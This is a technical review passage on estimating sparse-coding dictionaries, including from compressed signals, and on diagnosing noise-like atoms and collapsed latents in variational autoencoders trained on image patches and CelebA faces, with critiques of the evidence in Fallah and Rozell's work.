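With the single-pixel dictionary and perfect codes, the inverse completely removes a background that the plain average would leave. When one pixel is bright, each of the other 255 is also bright with probability 7/255, or about 2.7%, so the plain average for that pixel's unit would show the right pixel at full strength and all the others at 2.7%. This background is faint at each pixel, but as a vector it is 44% as long as the true atom. Centring the codes would also remove most of it, but the regression doesn't need centring here because the patches are exact sums of atoms with no constant term.

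These tests are strong evidence that the estimate works when the data fit the model. They are easy in some ways, since every active atom has the same weight and the dictionary accounts for everything in the patches. In a harder version, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the cosine patches and compared their method with compressed sensing that used the true dictionary. Without noise, compressed sensing reconstructed the patches almost perfectly, at 308 dB. The two methods performed almost equally well over a wide range of noise levels, and knowing the dictionary became an advantage again only when the noise was very strong.

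### Natural images

Photographs have no true dictionary to compare with, but sparse coding of uncompressed natural patches is well known to give Gabor-like atoms, which can serve as a reference. Isely and colleagues found similar atoms in RM after training on patches compressed by half. They also passed the signal through three successive model areas, compressing it each time, and the atoms at every stage were still Gabor-like.

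The reconstructions were slightly better than those from compressed sensing with a dictionary learned from full patches. Isely and colleagues gave this difference little weight because both methods are sensitive to the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the best strength may differ between them.

Hillar and Sommer illustrate the same effect with two side-by-side pictures. The first shows a dictionary trained on compressed natural patches, whose columns look random. The second shows the result of correlating the full patches with the same model's codes, which gives clear Gabor patterns. They conclude that visible structure in a learned dictionary should not be the only criterion of success.

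The true atoms can also look like noise. Nelson and colleagues drew some of their synthetic dictionaries at random, so even a perfectly recovered atom from one of those dictionaries would have no visible structure. A noise-like estimated atom is evidence of an unused latent only if there is reason to expect the real features to have visible structure. We can expect this for whitened natural patches, because many algorithms and datasets give Gabor-like atoms.

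*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) applies sparse coding of compressed signals to artificial neural networks, treating their activations as compressed mixtures of many sparse features. The projection is unknown here too, but the uncompressed features are not available for a regression, so analysts usually interpret the learned dictionary and codes directly.

### Local wiring

A dense random Φ is a poor model of the eye because it would connect every output cell of the retina to every light receptor, whereas a real output cell pools signals from a small region. Fallah, Willats and colleagues (2020), in *Learning sparse codes from compressed representations with biologically plausible local wiring constraints*, tested whether the method still works when Φ has only local connections like these.

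They used a block-diagonal matrix, which divides the pixels into separate groups and mixes only within each group, and a banded matrix, in which each measurement combines a window of pixels that partly overlaps the next measurement's window. In the most local version, each measurement combined only 16 of the 256 pixels. They listed the pixels along a winding curve through the patch so that neighbours in the list were also neighbours in the image.

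Local wiring can make recovery harder. In the most local block-diagonal design, each group of 16 pixels has only eight measurements. If the true atoms were single pixels and all eight active ones fell in the same group, those measurements could not determine the code uniquely, because the spark condition requires 16. Atoms that spread across the whole patch avoid this problem. Fallah and colleagues proved a recovery theorem for the Fourier basis, whose atoms are waves that span the patch, with either kind of local matrix. The required number of measurements grows roughly in proportion to the number of active atoms, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on how local the wiring is.

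The experiments used 80,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from eight whitened photographs, each patch compressed to 128 measurements. The regression used uncompressed versions of 10% of the patches. The estimated atoms looked much the same for dense, block-diagonal and banded wiring, and they resembled the atoms from sparse coding without compression.

They fitted a Gabor function to every atom and compared the fitted shapes with published measurements of cells in macaque primary visual cortex. The atoms covered a broadly similar range of shapes but were generally smaller than the cells' receptive fields (the patterns to which the cells respond). The receptive fields were also more symmetric than the atoms from every model except the banded one. Sparse coding without compression had the same mismatches, so compression is probably not their cause.

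As a more direct test, Fallah and colleagues used the estimated dictionary to find sparse codes for 20,000 uncompressed patches from two other photographs. The resulting objective value, which combines the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, was close to that of a dictionary learned from uncompressed patches, and it changed little with the type of wiring.

This shows that the estimated dictionary as a whole describes natural patches well, which a visual comparison cannot establish. It is weaker evidence about single atoms, because a few useless atoms among hundreds would hardly change the total loss when the sparse code can leave their coefficients at zero. To test one atom this way, the analyst would have to remove it, code the patches again and measure how much the loss rises.

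## Image-patch models whose dictionary can be inspected directly

If a model has a linear decoder, the regression is unnecessary because the atoms are the columns of the trained decoder. Some of these atoms also look like noise, which must come from training because the atoms aren't estimated from a sample of codes.

Before they turned to faces, Fallah and Rozell trained several models of this kind with 256 atoms on 80,000 whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and compared priors for the latents. A Laplacian prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal one. Barello, Charles and Pillow combined it with a linear decoder in 2018 and called the result a sparse-coding variational autoencoder. Its latents are often near zero but never exactly zero. A *spike-and-slab* prior allows exact zeros, because each latent is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise comes from a continuous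 distribution. The baseline was FISTA, which iteratively finds a sparse code for each patch.

Fallah and Rozell's own method gets exact zeros by thresholding. For each latent, the encoder outputs the centre μ and scale b of a Laplace distribution, and the model draws a value from it. If the value lies within a threshold λ of μ, the latent becomes zero. Otherwise the value moves towards μ by λ. Because the tails of a Laplace distribution are exponential, the part beyond the threshold keeps its original shape, so the result is exactly a spike-and-slab distribution. The latent is nonzero with probability exp(−λ/b), which is about 8% for the prior scale of 0.1 and the threshold of 0.25 in these experiments. A small change in the drawn value usually leaves a zero latent at zero, which would block the training signal, so training computes the gradient as if thresholding were absent.

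With the Laplacian prior, a few atoms resembled Gabor wavelets and most resembled noise. With the spike-and-slab and thresholded priors, nearly all the atoms resembled wavelets, much as they did with FISTA. In these runs, the models drew 20 codes for each patch and trained on the one with the best objective value. The table also gives the losses for training with a single draw.

| Prior or method | Loss, 1 draw | Loss, 20 draws |
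|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Laplacian | 596 | 579 |
| Spike-and-slab | 252 | 239 |
| Thresholded Gaussian | 232 | 230 |
| Thresholded Laplacian | 198 | 194 |
| FISTA | 101 | – |

The loss is the squared error plus 20 times the sum of the latents' absolute values, plus a small penalty on the size of the dictionary. It is weak evidence about the atoms because the penalty on the codes can dominate it. A Laplace variable with scale 0.1 has an average absolute value of 0.1, so if all 256 latents followed the prior, the penalty on the codes would be 20 × 256 × 0.1 = 512, which is most of the Laplacian model's 579. Thresholding the same values at 0.25 would cut that penalty to about 42, so the exact zeros could account for the whole gap between 579 and 194, whatever the atoms look like. The order is reversed on a different loss, a tight estimate of the quantity that variational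 training minimises. On that loss, where lower is better, the Gaussian and Laplacian models scored about 0.22 and the thresholded Laplacian scored 1.13.

The number of draws affected the atoms more than it affected the loss. With one draw, the spike-and-slab model had no clear wavelets, although its loss was only about 5% higher than with 20 draws. Only the thresholded Laplacian learned wavelets from a single draw. Fallah and Rozell suspect that the spike-and-slab model's gradients were too noisy. So the same data and prior can give a clean or poor dictionary, depending on training.

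### Two measures of collapse

Fallah and Rozell measured posterior collapse and a new quantity they called feature collapse. A latent is in feature collapse if its value stays within 0.01 of zero on at least 95% of inputs. They measured both only in the thresholded Laplacian model, so they did not test whether the noisy atoms of the plain Laplacian model belonged to unused latents.

With the true derivative of the threshold, all three single-draw training runs failed numerically, and training with 20 draws made every latent collapse on both measures. With the modified gradient, posterior collapse was 4.17% with one draw (about 11 of the 256 latents) and 4.56% with 20 draws (about 12), and feature collapse was zero.

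The two measures can disagree because a latent in posterior collapse is still sometimes active. Its values come from the prior before thresholding, so about 7% of them end up further than 0.01 from zero, which is too many to count as feature collapse. Such a latent is active about as often as a normal sparse latent, but its activity is random.

### Why an unneeded column shrinks

With a linear decoder, the effect of sampling noise on the reconstruction has a simple formula. Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, give the expected squared error for one item as

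‖x − Am‖² + Σⱼ ‖aⱼ‖² Var(zⱼ)

Here m is the mean code, aⱼ is the j-th atom and Var(zⱼ) is the variance of the encoder's distribution for latent j. The second term is the error caused by feeding noise to the decoder. An unused latent cannot lower the first term, so a nonzero atom would only add to the error, and the best atom is zero.

The linear theory of Lucas and colleagues predicts that a component with variance v gets a column of length √(v − s²), where s² is the variance of the decoder noise, and that the column vanishes if v is no greater than s². If s² is 1, components with variances of 4 and 1.5 get columns of length 1.73 and 0.71, while a component with variance 0.5 gets a zero column, and the model treats variation in that direction as noise.

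The same analysis shows that when a column starts near zero, any small part of it that lies along an unused component grows during training if v is above s² and shrinks if v is below it. If the analyst fixes s² at too high a value, the zero columns stay at zero. If the model learns s², this noise estimate can fall until the useful directions start to grow. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the variational objective adds no local optima to those of the exact likelihood, so the divergence term does not cause the model to get stuck in the linear case.

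Deep models follow the theory only partly. Lucas and colleagues trained networks with 200 latents on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted a latent as collapsed if its divergence stayed below 0.01 on at least 99% of inputs. With the noise variance s² fixed at 10, about 90% of the latents collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. When the model learned s², the share that collapsed still depended on the starting value. Starting values of 10 and 0.01 led to similar final values, 1.32 and 1.19, but 74% of the latents collapsed when s² started at 10 and 23% when it started at 0.01.

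If unneeded atoms shrink to zero, a small norm is a reasonable sign that an atom is unused. When Fallah and Rozell tested whether repeated draws for the same patch activate the same latents, they included only atoms with a squared norm above 0.1 and treated the rest as undeveloped. Training on the best of several draws gave more consistent sets of active latents than averaging over the draws. Averaging also produced several near-copies of the same atom, so a latent whose atom is a clear wavelet can still add little to the others.

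The theory predicts blank columns, but published dictionaries contain noisy ones. One likely reason is training on small batches. Each batch has chance correlations between the latent and the patches, which keep pushing the column away from zero. This leaves a small random pattern that looks strong when the column is displayed at full contrast.

A thresholded latent that is zero on every patch gives a different kind of noise. Its dictionary column has no effect on the error, so only the penalty on the dictionary's size changes it. Under plain gradient descent with Fallah and Rozell's settings (300 passes through the data in batches of 100, a learning rate that starts at 0.5 and falls by 1% per pass, and a penalty weight of 0.0001), the column would shrink to about 0.05% of its starting length. The penalty shrinks every entry by the same factor, so the column would keep its initial random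 pattern.

### Columns that cannot shrink

Some models fix the length of every dictionary column, so an unneeded column cannot shrink towards zero. In *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs*, Velychko, Fischer and colleagues (2024) used columns of length 1 and gave each latent a Laplacian prior with its own learned scale. They showed that when the scales and the noise variance are optimal, the variational objective equals a combination of three entropies. This gave them an exact formula to optimise without random sampling.

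Velychko and colleagues trained a model with 400 atoms on whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels. About half of the atoms became high-frequency textures that contributed little to the reconstruction. More than 200 of the prior scales were close to zero, which the researchers took as a hint of posterior collapse. When they doubled the weight on the prior's entropy, which favours sparser codes, the model instead learned a full set of localised Gabor-like atoms.

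Every atom has a squared norm of 1, so all 400 would pass Fallah and Rozell's cutoff of 0.1. The prior scale replaces the norm as the quantity to check. At the optimum, it equals the latent's average absolute value, so a scale near zero means that the latent is usually close to zero.

This type of disuse also makes sampled codes less useful for estimating atoms, because the prior itself has shrunk and even the sampled code of a collapsed latent barely varies. If the scale is 0.001, the code's variance is about 0.000002. A regression on 204,800 patches, the number in this study, would then estimate each pixel of the atom with an error of about 1.6 times the residuals' standard deviation. With a scale of 1, the error would be a thousand times smaller. Multiplying each atom by the standard deviation of its latent removes this difference in error.

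Noisy atoms can also be temporary. Velychko and colleagues tried a schedule that gave the reconstruction little weight in the first epochs. Some latents collapsed, their scales shrank, and their atoms became noisy and spread over the whole patch. The noisy atoms disappeared once the schedule ended and the reconstruction had its full weight. Someone who looked at the dictionary early in training would have seen unused latents that later became useful.

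### Counting dead units

Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, tested directly whether noisy atoms go with unused latents. Their latents are whole-number counts, like the number of times a neuron fires. Each latent has a learned prior rate r, the average count expected before the model sees the patch. The encoder multiplies this rate by a factor δ for each patch, and the model draws a count from the Poisson distribution with rate rδ. The divergence from the prior is

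r(1 − δ + δ log δ)

It is proportional to r, so the objective favours low rates, and sparse codes follow without a separate penalty.

Vafaii and colleagues trained models with Poisson, Gaussian and Laplacian latents on 16-by-16-pixel patches, using 512 atoms each, and displayed the complete dictionaries. The Poisson model learned Gabor-like atoms of many positions, orientations and sizes. The Gaussian model learned principal components and many noisy atoms. The Laplacian model learned Gabor-like atoms and many noisy ones. Vafaii and colleagues note that earlier papers on Laplacian latents had not shown complete dictionaries, so readers could not tell how many atoms were noisy.

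To count dead latents, they made a histogram of the latents' divergences, looked for a gap between the very small values and the rest, and counted the latents below the gap as dead. One comparison model encodes each patch as one of 512 categories and so has only one divergence, so they used the norms of its decoder's columns instead. The table shows the share of active latents in the other models when the encoder and decoder are linear. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

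| Model | Natural scenes | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 98.4% | 99.9% | 53.7% |
| Laplacian | 18.8% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian | 21.8% | 10.5% | 2.7% |

On natural scenes, about 80% of the latents in the Gaussian and Laplacian models were dead, which fits the large number of noisy atoms. This is the best evidence so far for Fallah and Rozell's interpretation, at least for models with a Gaussian or Laplacian prior. But it compares only the total numbers of dead latents and noisy atoms, so a few noisy atoms could still belong to active latents.

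The linear theory explains part of the Gaussian result. Patches of this size have only 256 principal components, so at least half of the 512 columns must be zero at the optimum. The loss that Vafaii and colleagues used corresponds to a noise variance of 0.5. If training reached the optimum, the active latents, of which there are about 112, are the components with variance above 0.5.

Counts based on divergence can miss latents that matter on only a few patches. Suppose a Poisson latent has a prior rate of 0.001, and its factor δ is 1,000 on one patch in 1,000 and near zero on the others. Its divergence is about 5.9 nats on the rare patch, where it is highly informative, but only 0.001 nats on the rest. This latent would count as collapsed under the criterion used by Fallah and Rozell, and also under the stricter one used by Lucas and colleagues. Its divergence averaged over all patches is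 about 0.007 nats, so it could easily fall among the dead units in a histogram.

The column norm is also less reliable in a Poisson model. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its rate, so a dead latent, whose rate is near zero, adds almost no noise, and the term that shrinks unneeded columns in a Gaussian model disappears. The latent's column can then stay long and keep its random initial values.

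Vafaii and Yates later varied the number of latents from 64 to 2,048 and the weight on the divergence from 0.01 to 8, and measured the proportion of zeros in the codes. In the Poisson model, this proportion rose steadily with the weight, almost to 100%. In a Gaussian model that replaces negative draws with zero, it stayed near 50% for all weights of 1 or more. A fully collapsed latent in the Gaussian model would also be zero on half of the draws, so the proportion of zeros cannot identify unused latents there.

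### Latents used on only some inputs

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, a latent that is useful for only a few inputs may end up unused for all of them. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, trace this to the noise in inactive latents. On inputs that don't need the latent, its sampled code is white noise, and the decoder can block the noise only by giving the latent a weight of zero. That weight applies to every input, so the latent is also lost on those where it would have helped.

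To fix this, they multiply each sampled latent by 1 − σ, where σ is the encoder's standard deviation for that latent and input. When a latent is inactive, σ is near 1, so the decoder receives a value near zero. When it is active, σ is near 0 and the sampled value passes through almost unchanged. The decoder can therefore keep a nonzero column for the latent, because little of the noise reaches it when the latent is inactive.

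These gated codes would also suit the least-squares estimate, because the gate removes the noise that shortens the estimated atoms of such latents. The regression therefore recovers these atoms at nearly their full length.

### Good atoms with poor codes

A clean learned dictionary doesn't guarantee a good encoder. Vafaii and colleagues found that the Poisson model reconstructed patches much less accurately than the best model trained with the locally competitive algorithm, an iterative sparse coding method, at similar sparsity. When they kept the Poisson model's dictionary but used the iterative algorithm to find the codes, most of the gap closed. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) also attributes the gap to the encoder, which has to produce a code in one pass.

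An estimated dictionary for such a model could therefore look worse than the learned one.

### Comparing learned and estimated atoms

The two kinds of dictionary are closely related when the decoder is linear. Once training has converged, the derivative of the loss with respect to the dictionary is zero. If the loss is the average squared error over n items plus κ‖A‖², the learned dictionary satisfies

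A = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + nκI)⁻¹

where Z holds the codes that the decoder received. This is the ridge estimate. A researcher can thus run the regression on patches that the model has not seen and compare each estimated atom with the learned column. The comparison helps to separate several sources of noise.

- *Leftover initial values:* The learned column correlates strongly with its own starting values and has no relation to the estimated atom. Saving the initial dictionary makes this check easy.
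- *A fitted fine texture:* The estimated atom reproduces the learned column, and two halves of the data give the same picture. Removing the atom and coding the patches again raises the error, even if only slightly.
- *Overfitting:* The learned column reappears in a regression on the training patches but not on new ones. Vafaii and colleagues saw signs of overfitting on natural scenes when models with linear encoders had more than 512 latents.
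- *Sampling error:* The learned column is blank or very short, while the estimated atom shows noise that changes from one half of the data to the other.

The textures that Velychko and colleagues found could have been fitted to the data, since those atoms contributed a little to the reconstruction. They could also be partly leftover noise, because a column gets almost no training signal when its latent barely varies. The prior scales alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the regression could if the latents still vary enough for a stable estimate.

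## Face images: a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA

A deep decoder has no columns to compare with the estimated atoms, so the regression's results can't be checked that way. Fallah and Rozell applied the regression to models trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

### The models

Fallah and Rozell trained on 150,000 photographs and kept 19,000 for validation. They cropped each photograph to its central 140 by 140 pixels, shrank it to 64 by 64, and randomly flipped training images left to right. The encoder's five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduce the image's 12,288 values to 256 numbers. The model computes the distribution of every latent from these 256 numbers. The decoder expands the code to 1,024 numbers and builds an image from them in five more layers.

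The models differ in their priors. One is an ordinary variational autoencoder with a Gaussian prior. The sparse models have either a spike-and-slab prior or a thresholded Gaussian one, and in one version the encoder also sets the threshold for each latent and image. Fallah and Rozell displayed atoms for models with 64, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. For the sparse model in the main pictures, the target is 5% nonzero latents in their paper but 10% in their conference slides.

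### From the encoder to the pictures

Fallah and Rozell kept the trained encoder fixed, drew a code for each image, regressed the images on these codes to estimate a dictionary, and sorted its atoms by norm. The main paper shows the atoms with the largest norms and a random selection from the middle of the ranking. The appendix shows atoms at even intervals through the whole ranking.

The paper doesn't state how many images the regression used or whether they came from the training or the validation set. It also doesn't mention centring or the brightness scale of the pictures. Fallah published the code on GitHub as kfallah, in the repository *Variational Sparse Coding*, which includes a notebook that produces these pictures.

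The regression estimates one atom per latent, so it needs more images when there are more latents. With d latents and n images, the sampling error is about what it would be with n − d images if the other latents were already accounted for. For 512 latents and 1,000 images, the error is therefore about what 488 images would give under that condition. A model with 4,096 latents needs more than 4,096 images for the inverse to exist.

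Sampled codes are probably essential here. In the patch models, the mean of each latent is a linear function of the encoder's last 256 numbers, and the face models appear to have the same design. If so, the means of the 512 latents can vary in at most 256 independent directions, so ZZᵀ has no inverse when it is computed from mean codes. Sampling adds separate noise to each latent, which makes the matrix invertible.

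Centring the images could change how the atoms look. Without it, the linear fit also has to reproduce the average face from the codes. An unused latent with a mean of zero still correlates slightly with this constant image by chance. If the average face has pixel values around 0.4 and the residuals are around 0.1, the latent's atom would be mostly a faint average face or its negative. If the Gaussian model's noise-like atoms are sampling error, they therefore suggest that Fallah and Rozell centred the images.

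Sparse codes are more prone to this problem because a latent that is usually zero and otherwise positive has a nonzero mean. Suppose each of 512 independent latents equals 1 on 5% of the images and zero on the rest. An uncentred regression then adds the average face to every atom at about 4% strength, even if the latent has nothing to do with the image. Displayed at full contrast, such an atom would look like a clean face. The effect is weaker for thresholded latents, which can take either sign, and centring both the images and the codes would remove it.

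### What the atoms looked like

In the Gaussian model with 512 latents, the eight largest atoms resembled variations, such as skin colour, background colour and hairstyle, that earlier work had found by changing one latent at a time in a decoder. The atoms from the middle of the ranking resembled noise. In the sparse model, both groups of atoms looked more like features of the training images.

Fallah and Rozell attribute the contrast to the Gaussian model's poor statistical efficiency, which they take as a sign that some latents hold no useful information. The pictures alone can't establish this, because they come from one training run per model and the atoms' resemblance to face features was judged by eye. The case therefore depends on a measure of redundancy and a comparison with the attribute labels.

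### Multi-information

The redundancy measure is *multi-information*, the sum of the entropies of the individual latents minus the entropy of the whole code:

I(z) = Σⱼ h(zⱼ) − h(z)

Multi-information captures every kind of statistical dependence and is zero only when all the dimensions are independent, as *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* explains. Two normal latents with a correlation of 0.8 have a multi-information of about 0.51 nats.

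If the codes are normally distributed, the multi-information is the sum of −½ log(1 − R²) over all latents, where the latents are taken in any order and R² is the share of each one's variance that the earlier ones linearly predict. A factor of this form also appears in the regression formula for an atom's sampling error, so high multi-information suggests that the atoms may be noisy.

Fallah and Rozell measured multi-information in both the patch and the face models. In the patch models with 256 latents, it was 736 for the Gaussian prior, 534 for the Laplacian, 176 for the thresholded Gaussian and 87.5 for FISTA. In the face models, it grew with the number of latents, faster in the Gaussian model than in the sparse ones.

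These numbers are large enough to call for caution. If the Gaussian patch codes are close to normal and the units are nats, 736 is 2.9 nats per latent. The earlier latents would then predict about 99.7% of a typical latent's variance, which would make its atom's sampling error about 18 times as large as with uncorrelated codes. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the estimate is unreliable, because the joint entropy of hundreds of variables is hard to estimate. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that earlier studies of natural images disagreed widely about a related quantity. Some found almost no dependence beyond simple correlations, while others found that removing the remaining dependence more than doubled the gain.

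Comparing dense and sparse codes is harder still. A latent that is often exactly zero has no finite differential entropy, so the formula above does not apply directly. If the analyst sorts the values into bins instead, multi-information cannot exceed the sum of the latents' entropies, and sparse latents have lower entropy. A dense latent spread evenly over ten bins has an entropy of 2.3 nats, while one that is zero on 90% of images and spread evenly over ten bins on the rest has only 0.56 nats. A sparse model can therefore get a lower score simply because its latents are usually zero.

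Even an accurate estimate would not support the inference about unused latents in the way that Fallah and Rozell suggest. The encoder draws the noise for each latent independently, so once the image is fixed, the sampled latents are independent. It follows that

I(z) ≤ Σⱼ I(zⱼ; x)

where I(zⱼ; x) is the information that latent j carries about the image. An unused latent contributes zero to the right-hand side. It also contributes nothing to the multi-information, since its value is noise that is independent of everything else. High multi-information in sampled codes therefore has to come from latents that carry information and share it with one another. Such latents may be wasteful, but they are not empty.

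Collapsed latents could, however, raise the multi-information of mean codes. Multi-information doesn't change when a latent is rescaled, so the tiny fluctuations in a collapsed latent's mean count as much as the large ones in a used latent, and they often correlate with other latents. The paper refers only to "inferred codes" for this measurement, which doesn't specify whether they are means.

### Matching latents to labels

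The second piece of evidence uses CelebA's attribute labels. For each attribute and each latent, Fallah and Rozell computed the *point-biserial correlation*, which is the ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no label:

r = [(M₁ − M₀)/s] · √(n₁n₀)/N

Here M₁ and M₀ are the latent's average values on images with and without the attribute, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images in those two groups, N is their total, and s is the latent's standard deviation. If 20% of the images have the attribute and the two averages are one standard deviation apart, r is 0.4.

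The printed formula divides by √N where it should divide by N, which makes every value too large by the same factor but leaves the order unchanged. The paper also describes s as the standard deviation "over all features". If that means one value pooled over all latents, the ranking would favour latents with a large spread.

For each of several attributes, Fallah and Rozell displayed the atom of the latent with the largest absolute correlation to that attribute. In the sparse models, the atoms looked like their attributes. This is evidence that the regression can recover meaningful features from a deep model's codes, since the labels weren't used in training.

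The check is harder to use for comparing models, because sparse latents can correlate more strongly with rare attributes regardless of what the models have learned about faces. If an attribute occurs in 5% of images, a normally distributed latent can correlate with it at no more than 0.47. A sparse latent that is active on exactly those images, with exponentially distributed values, reaches 0.70.

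Correlated attributes cause another problem. Suppose the labels for lipstick and sex correlate at 0.8. One latent correlates with sex at 0.9 and is related to lipstick only through sex, so its correlation with lipstick is 0.72. A second latent responds only to lip colour but is affected by lighting, so it correlates with the lipstick label at 0.6. The check selects the sex latent, whose atom may show hair and jaw shape as well as lips. A viewer who expects lipstick could easily accept this picture.

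The regression removes such an overlap only when other latents encode the overlapping attribute. Suppose a latent's atom should be p, and an attribute with picture q is correlated with that latent. If no other latent encodes the attribute, the estimated atom is p + γq, where γ is the average change in the attribute per unit of the latent. If another latent does encode it, the regression assigns q to that latent instead.

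The check therefore uses different criteria to select a latent and to draw its picture. The correlation includes everything a latent shares with the label, while the atom leaves out whatever the other latents can predict. Suppose two latents both correlate strongly with the sex label, and at 0.98 with each other. The regression splits the picture between them and multiplies the sampling error by five, so neither atom may look much like the attribute. A redundant Gaussian model could therefore do badly in this comparison even if its codes contain the attribute. The plain code-weighted average would show the attribute in full for both latents.

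The check also provides little evidence about the noise-like atoms, because it selects only the best-matching latent for each attribute. The analyst could learn more by reversing it and finding the attribute most correlated with each latent that has a noise-like atom. A strong correlation would show that the latent is informative, but a weak one would be less conclusive, because the 40 labels leave out most of what varies between photographs.

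### Principal and independent components of faces

Fallah and Rozell liken their pictures to earlier results on faces from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds uncorrelated codes, while ICA also tries to remove all other statistical dependence. Bartlett, Movellan and Sejnowski (2002), in *Face Recognition by Independent Component Analysis*, compared the two on 60-by-50-pixel photographs of 425 people. They first reduced the photographs to 200 principal components, which accounted for over 98% of the variance.

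They used ICA in two ways. When they made the component images independent, each image covered a small region of the face. Making the codes independent instead gave components that looked like whole faces, more so than the principal components did. These codes were extremely sparse, with a kurtosis of 102.9, compared with 0.28 for the PCA codes and zero for a normal distribution. This second version is closer to a sparse variational autoencoder, whose prior also treats the latents as independent. In both versions, ICA cut the remaining dependence by more than half.

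Bartlett and colleagues point out that PCA and ICA describe the same space when all 200 components are kept. Each set of codes can be computed exactly from the other, so both contain the same information and give the same reconstructions. The independent components look more like faces only because ICA uses different axes. Similarly, a sparse prior may give the face models clearer atoms by dividing the information differently among the latents, without encoding more of it.

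Different axes can still be useful in practice. Bartlett and colleagues identified people by the angle between codes, which depends on the axes. With 85 components, the independent codes let them identify 76% of people photographed on a different day with the same expression, compared with 56% for PCA.

Principal components also show what to expect from ranking atoms by norm. If the codes are a dataset's principal component scores, the least-squares estimate returns the principal components exactly. When each score has variance 1, as the latents of a Gaussian variational autoencoder roughly do, an atom's norm equals the standard deviation of the data along that component. Components in the middle of the ranking then have much less variance than the first few and usually show finer patterns.

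### Why the middle atoms might look like noise

An unused latent would produce a noise-like atom, and unused latents occur in models trained on CelebA. In *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020) trained a Gaussian model with 32 latents on these photographs and found that about 26 carried information. The rest matched the prior, and changing them had almost no effect on the decoder's output.

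The expected number of unused latents in Fallah and Rozell's models depends on how the loss adds up the errors. Nakagawa and colleagues showed that a loss of squared error plus β times the divergence acts roughly as if every direction of variation received noise of variance β/2. A direction with less variance than that isn't worth encoding. Fallah and Rozell set β to 0.001 for faces, so the cutoff is 0.0005.

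For the patch models, the squared error is written as a sum over pixels. If the face models use the same sum, a direction is worth encoding even when it changes a typical pixel by only a twentieth of a grey level on a 255-level scale, so few latents would go unused for lack of variation in the data. If the code instead averages the error over all 12,288 values, the cutoff is 12,288 times higher and corresponds to almost six grey levels per pixel. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a total variance of at most 3,072, which is enough for no more than 500 directions above this cutoff. At least about 3,600 of the 4,096 latents would then be unused, and probably many more. These estimates are rough because they come from linear theory and ignore that the models are trained on the best of ten draws.

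The encoder's narrow last layer is a separate reason to expect trouble at 512 latents. If the latent means can vary in only 256 independent directions, at least 256 latents must be unused or repeat information from the rest. Atoms without a direction of their own would then begin at the middle of a ranking of all 512. Thresholding is nonlinear, so this limit only partly applies to the sparse models. Some of the contrast between the two models may therefore come from the narrow encoder. Repeating the experiment with a wider last layer would test this.

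An atom could also look like noise because its latent encodes fine detail that the decoder uses, such as a slight change in hair texture or in the position of an edge. Small components can matter for faces. Bartlett and colleagues found that PCA recognised people best with all 200 components and did worse with the first 20. But Davidenko (2007) gives a reason to doubt that most small components are meaningful. Many dimensions of a PCA face model are uninformative because facial features are not in the same place in every photograph. For example, averaging a face with wide-set eyes and one with narrow-set eyes gives four half-transparent eyes.

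Fallah and Rozell's results are evidence against fine detail as the main explanation. The Gaussian model's error on validation images rose slightly as they added latents. If the extra latents had captured real detail, the error should have fallen. The extra latents might have captured details specific to the training images, but those would not help with new faces.

The third possibility is that the latents overlap, and the reported multi-information supports this explanation more directly than the others. Latents that carry nearly the same information can have atoms that are mostly magnified sampling error, even though the decoder may respond strongly to all of them. Overlap would also explain why more latents didn't improve the reconstructions. It fits less well with the atoms' position in the ranking, since magnified errors make atoms longer and could push some towards the top.

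All three causes could be present in the same model. Unused latents probably account for some of the noise-like atoms, especially if the code averages the errors over pixels. But Fallah and Rozell cite redundancy as evidence, and redundant latents share information, so their redundancy doesn't show that the latents behind these atoms are unused.

### Checks on single latents

The explanations make different predictions for each latent with a noise-like atom. The table assumes sampled codes.

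| Check | Unused | Fine detail | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the prior | Near zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Variance that other latents predict | Almost none | Little | Most |
| Correlation between atoms from two halves of the data | Near zero | High with enough images | Low at first, rising with more images |
| Code-weighted average without the inverse | Noise | Fine texture | Recognisable face feature |
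| Decoder's response to a change in the latent | None | Slight | Often visible |

The split-half check can distinguish unused latents from those that encode fine detail only if the regression uses enough images. Suppose one standard deviation of a latent changes a typical pixel by 0.002, or half a grey level, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 512 latents and 150,000 images, the two estimates of the atom would correlate at about 0.97. With 2,000 images, the correlation would be about 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from chance in photographs with blotchy residuals. The interpretation of the published pictures therefore depends heavily on the number of images used, which is not reported.

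Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish weak latents from unused ones by averaging 1/σ² over the images, where σ² is the encoder's variance for the latent. The average is close to 1 for an unused latent and grows with the variation that a used latent explains. On artificial data with three sources whose variances had the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, this measure gave 1 : 4.4 : 17.7. In their CelebA model, the latents with the highest values controlled background brightness, face direction and hair colour, and those in the middle controlled smaller changes such as facial expression. The measure does not detect overlap, because two latents with the same content can both have a low σ². To detect overlap, the analyst has to regress each latent on the others.

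Fallah and Rozell's paper reports none of these checks for single latents in the face models. It gives posterior collapse rates only for the patch models, although the public code includes a script that measures collapse. According to kfallah, the script runs automatically at the end of training.

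## Reading the decoder itself: single codes, traversals and average slopes

The least-squares estimate does not use the decoder, but an analyst who has the whole model can also choose a code, decode it and look at the output. They can then see directly whether the decoder responds to a latent, which they could not tell from the face atoms.

### Traversals

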